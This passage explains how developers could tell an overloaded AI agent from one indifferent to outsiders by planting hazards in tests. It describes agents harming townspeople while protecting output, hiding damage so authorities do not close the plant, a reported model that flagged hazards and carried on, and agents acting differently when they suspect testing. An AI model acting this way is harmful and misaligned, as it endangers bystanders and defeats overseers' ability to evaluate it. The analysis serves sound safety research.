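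If a catastrophe would ruin almost any plan, even this agent has some reason to be careful. A disaster that destroyed the power supply would stop production, so the agent should watch for such a disaster. It has much less reason to watch for harm that kills people but leaves the plant running, or that happens after its task has ended. It might also pay attention to the town if it expected the authorities to close the plant over harm there, but it could protect its output equally well by hiding the damage.

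An overloaded agent cares about the town as much as it should but has too much else to track. An indifferent agent could cause the same accident, but the remedies differ. More computing power or a smaller job would help the overloaded agent. The indifferent agent needs different goals, or penalties that give it a reason to avoid the harm.

Developers could tell an overloaded agent from an indifferent one by planting dangers that are equally easy to spot, half of which threaten the agent's own task and half of which threaten only outsiders. If there were 50 of each, an overloaded agent might miss 20 of each, but only 8 of each if its workload were halved. An indifferent agent might miss 2 of the dangers to its own task and 45 of the dangers to outsiders, and a lighter workload would make little difference.

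The result would be harder to interpret if an agent cared slightly about outsiders. It would ignore small concerns while busy and notice them once it had spare capacity, so it would look partly indifferent and partly overloaded. Developers would also need to distinguish an agent that fails to look for hazards from one that notices them and carries on. In Alt's robot experiments, Claude Fable 5.2 had flagged the hazard in almost every episode where it went on to do harm, so its main problem was carrying on after noticing a hazard, rather than overload or a failure to look.

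An agent that realises it is being tested may also behave differently. If it expects its developers to retrain it for missing dangers to outsiders, those dangers affect its own goals, so it has a reason to look for them until the test is over.
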